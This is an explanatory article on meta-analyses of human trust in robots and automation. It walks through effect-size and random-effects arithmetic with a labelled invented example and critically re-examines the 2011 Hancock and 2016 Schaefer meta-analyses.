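# Meta-Analyses of What Makes People Trust Robots, Automation and AI

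## How a meta-analysis of trust works

Engineers and psychologists have studied people's trust in machines since the 1970s, first with automation such as autopilots and plant controllers, and later with robots and artificial intelligence (AI). The subject matters because people can trust machines too much or too little. In *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review, Lee and See describe Airbus A320 pilots who trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let it drift off course for 24 hours after a navigation system malfunctioned. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

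Researchers have since run many experiments and surveys to find out what raises or lowers trust. A good number are too small to be conclusive alone, and their results conflict. A meta-analysis combines such results statistically. The analyst collects the studies that meet stated criteria, puts each result on a common scale and takes a weighted average. Researchers have published meta-analyses of trust in machines since 2011, and a few definitions and one piece of arithmetic are enough to follow all of them.

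### Trust, dependence and calibration

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help achieve that person's goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The agent can be a machine or another person. Trust therefore requires that the person has something to lose if the agent fails, which is a problem for laboratory studies whose participants have little at stake.

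Trust is an attitude, whereas dependence is the behaviour of acting on a machine's advice or leaving a task to it. Many papers, including Lee and See's, call this behaviour reliance. Lee and See separate the two using a framework from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do, so a researcher who treats use as a measure of trust will mistake the effects of these factors for trust. The measured link between reported trust and actual use is weak.

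Researchers define trust in different ways. The most widely used definition in research on organisations, proposed by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman in 1995, is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Two questionnaires labelled "trust" may therefore measure different things, and a meta-analyst who pools them has to assume that the difference is small.

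Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and how well the machine performs. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust when trust falls short. If a warning system is right 95 times in 100 and its user expects 70, the user distrusts it in this sense, even if they speak well of it. Raising trust can also worsen calibration, as when a friendly voice increases trust without improving performance and the user already trusted the machine too much. Most pooled results concern how much trust people report, so a positive effect in a meta-analysis does not by itself show that designers should adopt a feature.

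An antecedent is a factor that researchers think raises or lowers trust. The usual way of sorting antecedents comes from the first meta-analysis on robots, by Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, who divided them into three groups:

- Human factors concern the user: expertise, personality, workload, a general propensity to trust.
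- Machine factors concern the robot, program or device. Hancock and colleagues split these again. Performance factors cover how well the machine does its task (reliability, false alarms, failure rate), and attribute factors cover what it is like apart from that (appearance, personality, physical closeness).
- Context factors, which they called environmental, concern the team and the task: culture, shared understanding within the team, the complexity and type of the work.

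Meta-analyses sort these factors into categories for convenience, and some factors could fit more than one. Whether a task is "complex" depends partly on who is doing it, and one study might count the way a robot speaks as an attribute while another counts it as a sign of competence.

### Experiments, surveys and their effect sizes

A meta-analysis of trust combines results from two kinds of study. In an experiment, the researcher changes one antecedent, randomly assigns people to the different versions, and compares their trust afterwards. The meta-analyst then divides the difference between two groups' mean trust scores by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), so that studies with different questionnaires can be compared. The result is called Cohen's d. For example, if people who used a reliable machine average 5.0 on a seven-point trust scale, people who used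 an unreliable one average 4.4, and the standard deviation is 1.2, then d = 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. With bell-shaped scores, about 69 percent of the first group would score above the second group's average.

Small samples make d a little too large on average, and Hedges' g is d corrected for this. The correction lowers d by about 4 percent with 20 participants and less than half a percent with 200, so readers can usually treat the two as the same.

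In a survey, the researcher asks the same people to rate, for instance, how reliable they find a machine and how much they trust it, without changing anything. The researcher then computes the correlation r between the two ratings. r ranges from −1 to +1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of variation that the two ratings have in common, which is 9 percent for r = .30.

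Only the experiment supports a causal claim. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except the version of the machine, so a difference in trust beyond chance must come from the version. A correlation between two ratings has several other possible explanations, which a larger survey would not rule out. People may judge a machine reliable because they already trust it. People who like technology in general may rate the machine highly on everything. Some respondents favour the upper end of any scale.

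An analyst can compute d for any two groups, including groups that nobody assigned, such as older and younger users, but that d is no better evidence of causation than a correlation. The size of d also depends on how much the experimenter changed the conditions. Cutting a machine's accuracy from 95 to 50 percent will usually lower trust more than cutting it from 95 to 90. When one antecedent has a larger d than another, part of the difference may therefore come from the researchers' choice of conditions.

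Meta-analysts often want all their results in one unit. For two groups of equal size the conversion is

r = d / √(d² + 4).

With d = 0.5 this gives 0.5/√4.25, or about .24. The formula does not fit every design. *Converting from d to r to z* (Pustejovsky, 2014) derives separate versions for controlled experiments, studies that compare only extreme groups, and studies that split a continuous variable in two, and notes that published guidance conflicts. Conversion also doesn't change the kind of evidence a study provides, so a survey correlation expressed as a d is still correlational evidence.

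Almost everyone quotes the benchmarks for effect sizes proposed by the psychologist Jacob Cohen: for d, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large; for r, the values are .10, .30 and .50. These are conventions that Cohen did not derive from research on machines. The two sets also disagree with each other, since a d of 0.8 converts to an r of only .37. Hancock and colleagues give Cohen's ranges for r as .10, .25 and .40, which are closer to the converted values. A correlation of .42 is therefore "large" in their paper but "medium" by the usual list, so the number is a safer guide than the label.

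### Pooling, step by step

Here are three experiments, invented for illustration. Each compares trust in a more reliable machine with trust in a less reliable one, using two equal groups.

| Invented study | Participants | d | Sampling variance | Fixed-effect weight (share) | Random-effects weight (share) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 (12.5%) | 3.92 (27%) |
| B | 80 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 20 (25%) | 4.87 (34%) |
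| C | 200 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 50 (62.5%) | 5.70 (39%) |

Sampling variance measures how much a study's result would vary by chance if researchers repeated the study with new participants from the same population. For d with equal groups, it is roughly 4 divided by the total number of participants (the exact formula adds a smaller term that grows with d). Study C has five times as many participants as study A, so its variance is about a fifth as large.

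The formulas that follow are those of Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues (2010), in *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis*. Each study's weight is 1 divided by its variance, so precise studies count for more. The pooled effect is the sum of weight times effect, divided by the sum of the weights:

(10 × 1.00 + 20 × 0.80 + 50 × 0.20) / 80 = 36/80 = 0.45.

The standard error of that average, its typical distance from the true value, is 1/√80, or 0.11. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of average effects compatible with the data, extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average, from 0.23 to 0.67.

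This is a fixed-effect analysis. Using it to generalise means assuming that all three studies estimate the same true effect, and that 1.00 and 0.20 differ only because of sampling error. That assumption is hard to believe for trust in machines, because the studies differ in their machines, tasks, participants and questionnaires.

The data allow a check. Take each study's distance from the pooled effect, square it, multiply by the weight and add up:

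Q = 10 × 0.55² + 20 × 0.35² + 50 × 0.25² = 8.6.

If the studies shared a single true effect, Q would on average equal the number of studies minus one, here 2. The excess of 6.6 is a sign of heterogeneity, which is variation in the true effects beyond what chance in sampling would produce. To convert the excess to the scale of d, the analyst divides it by a quantity that depends only on the weights, 80 − (10² + 20² + 50²)/80 = 42.5. The result, 0.155, is the between-study variance, usually written τ² (tau-squared). Its square root, τ, is 0.39, which is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects across studies.

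A random-effects analysis adds this 0.155 to every study's sampling variance before calculating the weights. The three studies then count almost equally, as the last column of the table shows, because each one estimates a different true effect and the large study can't stand in for the others. The pooled effect rises from 0.45 to 0.62, its standard error rises from 0.11 to 0.26, and the confidence interval widens to [0.10, 1.13].

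So the same three results yield two standard errors, one more than twice the other. The smaller includes only sampling error and measures uncertainty about these particular experiments. The larger also includes the between-study variance, so it measures uncertainty about the average effect across studies of this kind, which is what most readers want to know about. Adding participants to each experiment would not remove the difference. If each of the three experiments had a million participants and the true effects still varied as much, the larger standard error would be √(0.155/3), about 0.23. Only more studies would reduce it further. Borenstein and colleagues point out that a random-effects analysis with few studies can include tens of thousands of people and still have little power to detect an effect.

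Researchers fairly often overlook heterogeneity between studies. *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses* reports that, of 31 medical reviews that did not use a random-effects model, 26 had potentially moderate or large heterogeneity and did not justify ignoring it. Ignoring heterogeneity makes the confidence interval too narrow, so a surprisingly narrow interval around a pooled estimate of trust may mean that the analysis ignored it.

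The interval of 0.10 to 1.13 is probably still too narrow, because the calculation treats τ² as known and three studies are too few to estimate it precisely. The common Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman adjustment allows for that uncertainty and widens the interval to −0.43 to 1.67, which includes zero. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the main handbook for medical reviews, warns that with two or three studies the ordinary interval tends to be too narrow and the adjusted one too wide, and advises reviewers to compute both.

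Some meta-analyses of trust use a different method, developed by the organisational psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt and cited by Hancock and colleagues. *Hunter and Schmidt Method*, a guide from the makers of the statistics package metafor, explains that the analyst weights each correlation by its sample size and computes its sampling variance as (1 − r̄²)²/(n − 1), where r̄ is the weighted average correlation. With r̄ = .30 and 101 participants, the sampling variance is 0.0083, which gives a standard error of .09. The analyst then subtracts the sampling variance from the observed variance of the correlations and treats the remainder as real variation. Many users of the method also correct for unreliable questionnaires, because random error in either rating pulls a correlation towards zero. An observed r of .30 between scales with reliabilities of .80 and .75 becomes .30/√(.80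 × .75), or .39. Readers who compare two meta-analyses need to know whether both made this correction, because if only one did, the correction will have made its correlations larger.

### Spread, moderators and missing studies

To describe heterogeneity, authors most often report I², the percentage of the observed variation that comes from real differences between studies rather than sampling error. In the invented example it is 6.6/8.6, or 77 percent. *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* explains that I² is a proportion and does not measure how far apart the true effects lie, so the many authors who read such a figure as "high heterogeneity" are wrong. If each invented study had 1,000 participants and τ stayed at 0.39, I² would rise to about 97 percent, although the true effects would be exactly as spread out as before. The rough bands in the medical handbook also overlap, so 77 percent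 counts as both "substantial" and "considerable".

A more useful measure is the prediction interval, the range in which an analyst expects the true effect of a new, similar study to fall. *Meta-análisis* (Botella and Sánchez-Meca, 2024) gives an example in which the average d is 0.50 and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3. About one true effect in twenty would then be negative. A feature with effects like these would raise trust on average but lower it in a few settings. As studies accumulate, the confidence interval shrinks towards a point because it concerns only the average, while the prediction interval keeps some width because true effects still differ between settings.

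The formula for the prediction interval is M ± t × √(τ² + SE²), where M is the pooled effect, SE is its standard error, and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution that grows as the number of studies falls. Deeks and colleagues use one degree of freedom fewer than the number of studies, which gives −1.42 to 2.66 for the three invented experiments. Botella and Sánchez-Meca use two fewer, which gives an absurdly wide interval of −5.40 to 6.64. This example shows why Deeks and colleagues encourage the calculation only with about five or more studies. Published papers often omit the τ or τ² that readers need for the calculation. *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* found that only 26 percent of them reported either value.

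When true effects differ between studies, analysts look for moderators, which are features of studies that change the size of an effect, such as the type of machine. They split the studies into subgroups or use meta-regression, in which they predict each study's effect from its features. Deeks and colleagues advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies. To show that subgroups differ, analysts have to test the difference itself, but a very common mistake is to compare only whether each subgroup's result is statistically significant. Suppose reliability raises trust by 0.40 in studies of robots (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.70) and by 0.35 in a smaller set of studies of AI (−0.10 to 0.80). Only the first result is significant, but this does not show that reliability matters for robots only, because the two estimates are nearly equal and the second is just less precise. Even a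 real difference between subgroups is only a correlation, because studies were not randomly assigned to use robots or AI, and the two sets may also differ in their tasks, participants or decade.

These calculations assume that the analyst has found the relevant studies. Publication bias is the tendency for studies with clear, positive results to be published more often than studies that found little, which makes the average of the published studies too high. The usual warning sign is that smaller studies report larger effects. A trial with 40 participants needs a d of about 0.62 to reach statistical significance and one with 200 needs about 0.28, so if journals favour significant results, the small studies that get published will be those with big effects. The invented table shows this pattern, with the largest d in the smallest study. The cause could be publication bias, or the small experiments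 might have used cruder failures that really did reduce trust more, and three studies are too few to tell which. If it is bias, the random-effects average of 0.62 would be further from the truth than the other average of 0.45, because the random-effects method gives small studies extra weight.

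## Robots: the first meta-analysis, 2011

Hancock and colleagues, psychologists at two American universities and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, were the first to apply these methods to trust in robots. Earlier reviews had described what might affect trust but had not estimated how much. The Army paid for the work, and the team's examples are military. One bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and gave it Purple Hearts. Other soldiers, in Iraq in 2007, had a working robotic system called SWORD but never used it in the field, because they did not trust it to be safe after malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

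The journal article appeared in the autumn of 2011. A longer version followed in December as an Army technical report, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011). Its appendices list every effect that went into the averages, so readers can check the published figures, though several are hard to reproduce.

### What went in

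The team searched library databases in psychology and engineering, the Army laboratory's own reports and Google Scholar for papers on robots and trust. They asked experts in the military, industry and universities for papers they had missed and for factors that might affect trust. Then they searched again with 21 more terms, such as "false alarm", "workload" and "culture", until nothing new turned up. A paper had to meet four criteria:

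1. The researchers measured trust directly, as the outcome of an experimental manipulation.
2. The trust concerned a robot. Studies of automated decision aids did not qualify, because robots differ from such aids in moving around, sensing and acting on their surroundings.
3. People watched or interacted with the robot, whether it was physical, virtual or in augmented reality.
4. The paper reported enough to calculate an effect size.

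The first criterion is stricter than the analysis that followed. Half of that analysis uses correlations, and some of these are between two ratings the same people gave on one questionnaire.

The journal article reports that the search found 29 empirical papers, of which 10 supplied 69 correlations and 11 supplied 47 experimental effects. The technical report starts from 168 articles. The team excluded 78 that concerned trust in something other than a robot, 42 that had no data, and 29 that had data but did not measure trust as an outcome or did not report enough to calculate an effect, which left 19. The figure of 29 is therefore the number of empirical papers found in the journal article, but the number excluded at the last of these steps in the technical report. The reference lists of both versions mark 18 papers as included, four of which supplied both correlations and experimental effects.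 Two pairs of papers seem to report a single experiment each, so there are about 16 separate sets of data.

The team sorted the factors into the three parts already described (human, robot and environment) and split each part in two. The table shows which factors had at least one effect listed in the appendices and gives examples of those that had none.

| Part | Subgroup | Factors with data | Factors without data |
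|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Ability | engagement | expertise, prior experience, workload, situation awareness |
| Human | Characteristics | age and gender, personality, attitudes to robots, comfort with robots | self-confidence, propensity to trust |
| Robot | Performance | reliability, predictability, dependability, level of automation, behaviour | false alarms, failure rate |
| Robot | Attributes | proximity, robot's personality, type of robot, human likeness, adaptability | |
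| Environment | Team | culture, group membership, communication | shared mental models |
| Environment | Task | type of task | complexity, multitasking |

The model came from earlier literature and expert opinion. The meta-analysis did not test whether it groups the factors correctly, so the model is better read as a list of what to study. The meta-analysis has no data on false alarms or failure rate, two of the team's own examples of performance factors.

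### The published averages and their intervals

The next two tables give the main results. The last column of each is recalculated from the published variances and does not appear in either version of the paper.

**Correlations with trust**

| Factors | Studies | Participants | Mean r | Variance of r | Printed 95% interval | Recalculated interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 1,228 | .26 | .14 | .21 to .31 | .03 to .49 |
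| Robot | 8 | 882 | .24 | .21 | .16 to .31 | −.08 to .56 |
| Robot: performance | 5 | 607 | .34 | .43 | .25 to .43 | −.23 to .91 |
| Robot: attributes | 5 | 686 | .03 | .08 | −.09 to .15 | −.22 to .28 |
| Human | 7 | 727 | .09 | .14 | .00 to .19 | −.19 to .37 |
| Environment | 4 | 645 | .11 | .11 | .02 to .20 | −.22 to .44 |

**Experimental differences in trust**

| Factors | Studies | Participants | Mean d | Variance of d | Printed 95% interval | Recalculated interval |
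|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11 | 1,567 | .71 | .26 | .53 to .89 | .41 to 1.01 |
| Robot | 8 | 1,119 | .67 | .15 | .48 to .85 | .40 to .94 |
| Robot: performance | 2 | 554 | .71 | not given | not given | |
| Robot: attributes | 8 | 1,119 | .47 | .25 | .28 to .65 | .12 to .82 |
| Human | 2 | 202 | −.02 | not given | not given | |
| Environment | 5 | 609 | .47 | .21 | .23 to .71 | .07 to .87 |

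The team concluded from these figures that the robot matters most, especially its performance. The environment came second, and they found little evidence that the user's characteristics matter. The two performance results agree well, since a d of .71 converts to an r of .33. There is a larger gap between the two attribute results, where a d of .47 converts to an r of .23 but the correlational average is only .03.

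The top row of each table averages the effects of a robot's closeness, a user's nationality, the type of task and many other factors, so its size depends on which factors researchers happened to study. The .71 for "all factors" therefore doesn't predict how many standard deviations trust would rise after any particular change.

The printed intervals are too narrow to describe uncertainty about the average effect across studies. They match a formula that uses only sampling variance and leaves out differences between studies, as the smaller standard error did in the invented example above. For the performance correlations, the published sampling variance is .01, and this formula gives a standard error of √(.01/5), or about .045. Multiplying by 1.96 gives .09, and .34 ± .09 is the printed range of .25 to .43. The omitted differences are large. By the team's figures, sampling error accounts for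 3 percent of the variance in the performance correlations and 5 percent across all the correlations.

Putting the total variance into the same formula gives √(.43/5), or .29, and an interval from −.23 to .91, with zero well inside it. Among the correlational averages, only the overall one still has an interval above zero, and its lower limit is barely positive. The intervals for all the experimental averages with a published variance, however, stay above zero. Even the recalculated intervals are somewhat too narrow, because the multiplier of 1.96 suits large numbers of studies. With five studies the appropriate multiplier is 2.78, which would push the upper limit for performance above 1, the maximum possible correlation.

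A variance of .43 is very large for correlations, since it corresponds to a standard deviation of .66 on a scale from −1 to +1, and it may be a misprint. The averages of the five performance studies in the technical report have a variance of about .26, which is still very large and would give an interval of −.11 to .79. The conclusion is therefore the same with either figure.

Hancock and colleagues express some confidence that the experiments show "consistent and real effects", because none of the printed experimental intervals includes zero. An interval that excludes zero is evidence that the average effect is not zero, but it doesn't show that the effects are consistent. The variances in the same tables show that they were inconsistent.

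### Two experiments on performance

The experimental estimate for performance, d = .71, comes from two studies, a doctoral dissertation with an average effect of .71 and a 2010 conference paper by Tsui, Desai and Yanco with an average effect of .74. The team acknowledge that having only two studies may make the estimate unstable, but add that each found a sizeable effect.

The dissertation is Ross (2008), *Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*. Its title suggests the study may not have qualified, since the second criterion excluded studies of decision aids. Participants watched short video clips of an office building after an imagined terrorist attack and had to say whether each showed a terrorist, an unconscious civilian, a bomb or an empty room. An automated aid offered an answer, which they could accept or ignore. Ross told participants that a ground robot was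 searching the building, but a person had filmed the clips with a camera on a wheeled tripod.

The main experiment had 329 participants, most of whom worked with two aids at once. Each aid was right either 75 or 95 percent of the time. Ross told some participants that the advice came from two robots, with pictures of wheeled robots beside the recommendations, and others that it came from two students, with pictures of faces. A control group received no advice. Afterwards participants rated their trust in each adviser on nine-point scales.

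The result is more naturally evidence about automation than about robots, and Ross presents the work as a study of trust in automation and reliance on it. The team treated robots separately because of their mobility and physical action, but here participants only judged the accuracy of a label on a screen. Nothing moved near them or acted on anything. In a third of the conditions with advice, the supposed advisers were human. There is still a case for counting this as a robot study, because the third criterion allows virtual robots and many participants believed that robots were advising them. Hancock was one of the dissertation's two supervisors, so the team knew the material well.

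Ross's results on reliability are sensible. In an earlier experiment, 120 participants used a single aid whose accuracy ranged from 75 to 99 percent. Accuracy correlated .29 with trust and .66 with how often people agreed with the aid. Some of this agreement is automatic, because a more accurate aid more often matches an answer the participant reached alone. The effect of .71 in the meta-analysis is the average of nine comparisons ranging from −.08 to 1.12.

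The two-page conference paper studied bystanders to a robot rather than its operators. The performance effects that Hancock and colleagues took from it compare ways the robot behaved, and they summarise the finding as more trust in slower behaviour than in faster. Its six effects range from −.26 to 1.54. Designers can control a robot's speed, but a slower robot is not necessarily more reliable, and people may have felt safer near it for reasons unrelated to how well it did its job. So the experimental evidence that *reliability* raises trust in robots came from one dissertation, whose participants saw robots only in pictures.

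### The correlations behind the ranking

The correlational estimate for performance draws on five studies, whose average correlations in the technical report's appendix are .86, .62, .20, .03 and −.44. The two highest come from studies that, judging by their titles, were not about robots. One was a 1998 survey of pilots' opinions of cockpit automation, and the other was a 2004 study of trust in automation and the detection of deception. The technical report lists the 2004 paper among its excluded studies, under "Automation Trust", but counts five of its correlations in the results.

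The lowest figure, −.44, comes from *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, a 2004 paper by Kidd and Breazeal from the MIT Media Lab. They sat 82 people across a table from either a robot or a television showing the same robot, gave them a short task, and then had them rate the robot on several scales. The −.44 is the correlation between ratings of reliability and trustworthiness. Taken literally, it means that people who found the robot more reliable tended to trust it less.

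More likely, some scales ran in opposite directions. Ratings of trustworthiness also correlated −.48 with sincerity but +.52 with likeability, and robots rated as more likeable were also rated as less sincere and less reliable. In the paper's first experiment, which compared a robot with an animated character and a person, reliability correlated +.67 with liking and +.58 with credibility. If the sign is reversed, the correct value is +.44. Even then, the correlation would be weak evidence of cause, because the same people gave both ratings on the same questionnaire.

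Ross's dissertation supplied 26 of the 69 correlations, more than any other paper. Hancock and colleagues classed 11 of them as performance. These average only .03, although they come from the same work as the experimental effect of .71, and they do not include the correlation of .29 between an aid's actual accuracy and trust. The other 15 were classed as attributes, mostly as "anthropomorphism". Ross used a questionnaire to measure anthropomorphic tendencies as a trait of the participants, and the dissertation has an appendix of correlations between that trait and trust. Hancock's team may therefore have coded a human factor as an attribute of the robot.

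These details matter because the clearest support for the paper's main claim is the contrast between .34 for performance and .03 for attributes. With each study weighted equally, the appendix figures average about .25 for performance and .28 for attributes. The published analysis gave more weight to precise studies, but the largest known study, Ross's, averages near zero in both groups (.03 and −.01), so weighting it more heavily would lower both averages without separating them. Reversing the doubtful signs in Kidd and Breazeal's ratings of reliability and sincerity raises the equal-weight averages to about .43 and .35. This puts performance ahead, but by much less than in the published table. Without the two automation studies, the three remaining performance studies average −.07 with the signs as printed and .22 with the doubtful ones reversed.

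The experiments do not establish the ranking either. The published average effects are .71 for performance and .47 for attributes, but the recalculated interval for attributes, .12 to .82, includes .71. The team did not test the difference between the two groups. The two studies that varied both performance and attributes allow a fairer comparison. In Ross's dissertation, reliability had an average effect of .71 and the type of adviser .06. In the paper by Tsui and colleagues, the robot's behaviour had an average effect of .74, while the effects in six comparisons of robot types ranged from −.94 to .42. These results favour performance, but they come from only two studies and depend on what the researchers chose to vary. In two other studies, moving a robot from a television screen into the room, which counts as an attribute, had effects of about 1 or more.

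Performance probably matters to trust, but the 2011 data are too few and too mixed to rank it above attributes with any confidence. The later update of the robot analysis and the other meta-analyses reopen the question.

### Figures that do not add up

The mean for human factors in the experiments, −.02, is hard to derive from the two studies behind it. Cory Kidd's 2003 master's thesis compared men and women and found a difference of .01. A 2005 study of domestic robots by Scopelliti, Giuliani and Fornara had an average of −.88, meaning that older adults trusted robots less than young adults did. The simple average of these two figures is −.44.

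Sample sizes make the mismatch slightly worse. The thesis seems to report the same experiment as Kidd and Breazeal, who had 82 participants. The published total is 202, which leaves 120 for the study of age. The weighted mean is then

(82 × .01 + 120 × −.88) / 202 = −.52.

The figure would be −.02 only if the study of age carried about 3 percent of the weight. The −.02 may be another misprint, but Hancock and colleagues repeat it in the text and describe the effects of human factors as very small. The two studies found no difference by gender and a large difference by age. Neither result is strictly experimental, and neither bears on expertise, workload or personality.

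The paper contradicts itself more plainly on environmental factors. In the text, the team say that the correlational intervals for human and environmental factors both included zero, and conclude that neither is strongly associated with trust. But in their table the environmental interval runs from .02 to .20, which excludes zero. The recalculated interval, −.22 to .44, does include zero, so the cautious conclusion is right even though the printed numbers do not support it.

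The experimental average for the environment, .47, is hard to interpret for a different reason. Much of it comes from comparisons of national cultures, whose sign depends on which country comes first. Two studies found more trust among American than Chinese participants, with effects of .29 and .19. A third found more trust among Chinese than German participants, with an effect of 1.70, the largest of all 47 effects. All three entered the analysis as positive numbers, so their average gives some idea of how much national groups differ in trust, but culture is not a quantity that can be increased to raise trust.

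The handling of minus signs may also explain the headline figure of .71 for all experiments. The 11 study averages in the technical report have an unweighted mean of .47. Two of them are negative, one from a study of age and one from a study in which people trusted a less socially intelligent robot more. Dropping the two minus signs raises the mean to .71. The published variance of .26 is also closer to the variance without the minus signs (about .27) than to the variance with them (about .58). Dropping the signs also raises the average for robot factors from .56 to the published .67. However, unequal weights could have produced the same numbers by coincidence. The team do not mention dropping signs, and they write that a more positive effect means more trust.

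If they did drop the signs, .71 measures the average size of these factors' effects on trust, regardless of direction. That average would be positive even if every true effect were zero, because chance differences would no longer cancel out. An interval that excludes zero would therefore not be evidence that the factors affect trust.

### The team's own cautions

Hancock and colleagues write that their correlational results come from a limited number of studies and may change. They attribute the weak result for human factors to missing research and say it does not show that people's characteristics are unimportant. They could not divide the human and environmental factors any further. Yet their major practical lesson is that a robot's performance and attributes are the primary drivers of trust, and they recommend basing design and training guidelines on the estimates. The data are too limited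 to support this, especially the use of any particular estimate.

They also point out that nearly all the studies measured trust only once, by questionnaire, after a single interaction, so the data can't show how trust grows or how it recovers after a robot fails. They suggest adding physiological measures and games in which people risk something by trusting, since what people report can differ from what they do.

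The most serious caution, which appears only in the technical report, is that participants in these studies did not have to make themselves vulnerable to a robot. They said whether they *would* trust one, or acted in a simulation. The team adopt Lee and See's definition of trust, which requires uncertainty and vulnerability, so much of the evidence may not concern trust as they define it. Soldiers' decisions had prompted the work, but the team call the data "only weakly diagnostic of what warfighters do in the real world".

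## Automation: the 2016 meta-analysis

The 2011 team excluded automated decision aids and found very few studies of the user. An obvious remedy was to include other kinds of automation, which researchers had studied in more depth than robots. Kristin Schaefer, a member of that team, was first author of the expanded analysis. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, a 62-page Army Research Laboratory report by Schaefer, Billings and colleagues, came out in July 2014. Schaefer, Chen and colleagues published a journal article with the same main title in 2016. In the article's comparisons between groups, human factors matter almost as much to trust as the machine does, but in its correlations, trust is much more strongly related to the machine than to human factors.

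### From robots to all automation

Hancock and colleagues had treated robots as a separate case, but they conceded that researchers would need to show that people trust robots differently, and that few if any had compared robots with other automation directly. They also described the alternative of assuming that trust in robots and trust in other automation are basically alike, and making exceptions as evidence arrives. The 2014 report leans towards this alternative. It widens the scope on the grounds that automation is "a key dimension of a robot", so whatever affects trust in automation may also affect trust in robots.

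The 2016 article extends the earlier work to all of automation, which includes many kinds of machines and failures. The review chapter *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Lewis, Sycara and Walker, 2018) mentions experiments with simple target-recognition aids, with a controller that behaves erratically inside a larger automated system, and with robots that misread QR codes. People may also bring different expectations to different fields of use. Pak and colleagues (2017) examined this in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* because existing theories of trust in automation suggested it only indirectly. An average over all these settings is a reasonable first estimate, but it may not describe any one of them well.

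Schaefer and colleagues sorted antecedents into the same three groups as before, with "automation-related" factors replacing robot factors. Some antecedents still fit more than one group. In some experiments, people who knew beforehand that a system would make mistakes did not necessarily lose trust when it made them. Lewis and colleagues classify this under the system's predictability, but a coder could also call it a human factor, since the difference lies in what the person knows. Hancock and colleagues classify culture as an environmental factor, while *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) lists it with age, gender and personality as part of an individual's disposition to trust.

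Thirty studies supplied 164 pairwise effects, each a comparison between two conditions or groups, and 16 studies supplied 63 correlations. The 2011 analysis had 47 pairwise effects and 69 correlations. The number of correlations fell even though more studies supplied them, so the team must have dropped or combined some of the old ones. This was probably an improvement, because several of the old ones were doubtful.

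Thirty studies are still a small part of the research on automation. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, found 127 eligible studies from 2002 to mid-2013, though they also accepted studies of trust-related behaviour. According to Lewis and colleagues, most research in the field has related a machine's reliability to how much operators use it, often without measuring trust. Experiments that did not measure trust cannot be included in an average of trust scores, however good they are.

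### The pooled results

The table lists the published averages. The conversions use the formula given earlier for two equal groups and do not come from the article.

| Factors | Comparisons: g | Converted to r | Correlations: r | Converted to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | .48 | .23 | .34 | .72 |
| Human | .49 | .24 | .16 | .32 |
| Automation | .53 | .26 | .41 | .90 |
| Environment | too few to pool | | too few to pool | |

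In the comparisons, the effects of human and automation factors on trust differ by a negligible .04 of a standard deviation. In the correlations, automation factors share about 17 percent of their variation with trust, and human factors share about 3 percent.

The overall g of .48 is slightly lower than both averages in the rows below it. This may be because some of the studies it includes concerned the environment and found smaller effects. Another reason could be that the studies that contributed to both groups had unusually large effects, since each would count once in the overall average but twice in the rows below. In either case, the overall figure is not a good guide to the effect of any particular factor.

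The 2016 meta-analysis has no estimate for environmental factors, which is odd because Hancock and colleagues had pooled five experimental and four correlational studies of them from a narrower field. Either Schaefer's team now required more studies before calculating an average, or they coded fewer studies as environmental. The omission matters most for risk, which Lewis and colleagues think is the most important environmental influence. People are less willing to use automation when bad consequences are more likely, and once they have lost trust, they take longer to return to it if the risk is high. Risk is especially important to include if trust requires vulnerability, as it does in Lee and See's definition.

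The article's abstract gives averages without intervals, but the variances from 2011 allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty in the two gaps between human and automation factors. The estimate assumes that effects vary between studies as much as they did then (a variance of .26 for d and .14 for r), that the two averages are independent, and that every study contributed to both groups, which is the most generous assumption about the number of studies in each. The margin of error on each gap would then be about .26, making the gap .04 ± .26 in the comparisons and .25 ± .26 in the correlations.

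On these assumptions, the comparisons are compatible with a clear lead for either side, and the range for automation's lead in the correlations barely includes zero. The disagreement between the two kinds of study is even less certain. On the scale of r, one gap is .02 and the other .25, a difference of .23 with a margin of about .28, so chance could account for all of it. The calculation is crude, and better data on the spread of effects could narrow or widen the margins.

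Human factors look stronger in the comparisons than in the correlations (.24 against .16 on the scale of r), while automation factors look weaker (.26 against .41). If these differences are real, they may have different causes.

### Human factors and who can be assigned to them

Experimenters can vary participants' training, practice, workload and warnings about a machine's faults, but they cannot assign age, gender, upbringing or personality. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* lists those four as the human factors in its summary of research on people's disposition to trust automation, and describes that research as very limited. The .49 for human factors may therefore rest partly on comparisons of groups that experimenters did not assign, as the 2011 average for human factors did entirely.

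Such groups differ in several ways at once. Pak and colleagues studied young adults, older adults and people in the military. If the military group trusts a machine more, the reason could be training, occupation, age or the sort of person who enlists. We therefore can't use the .49 to predict that a training course would raise trust by half a standard deviation.

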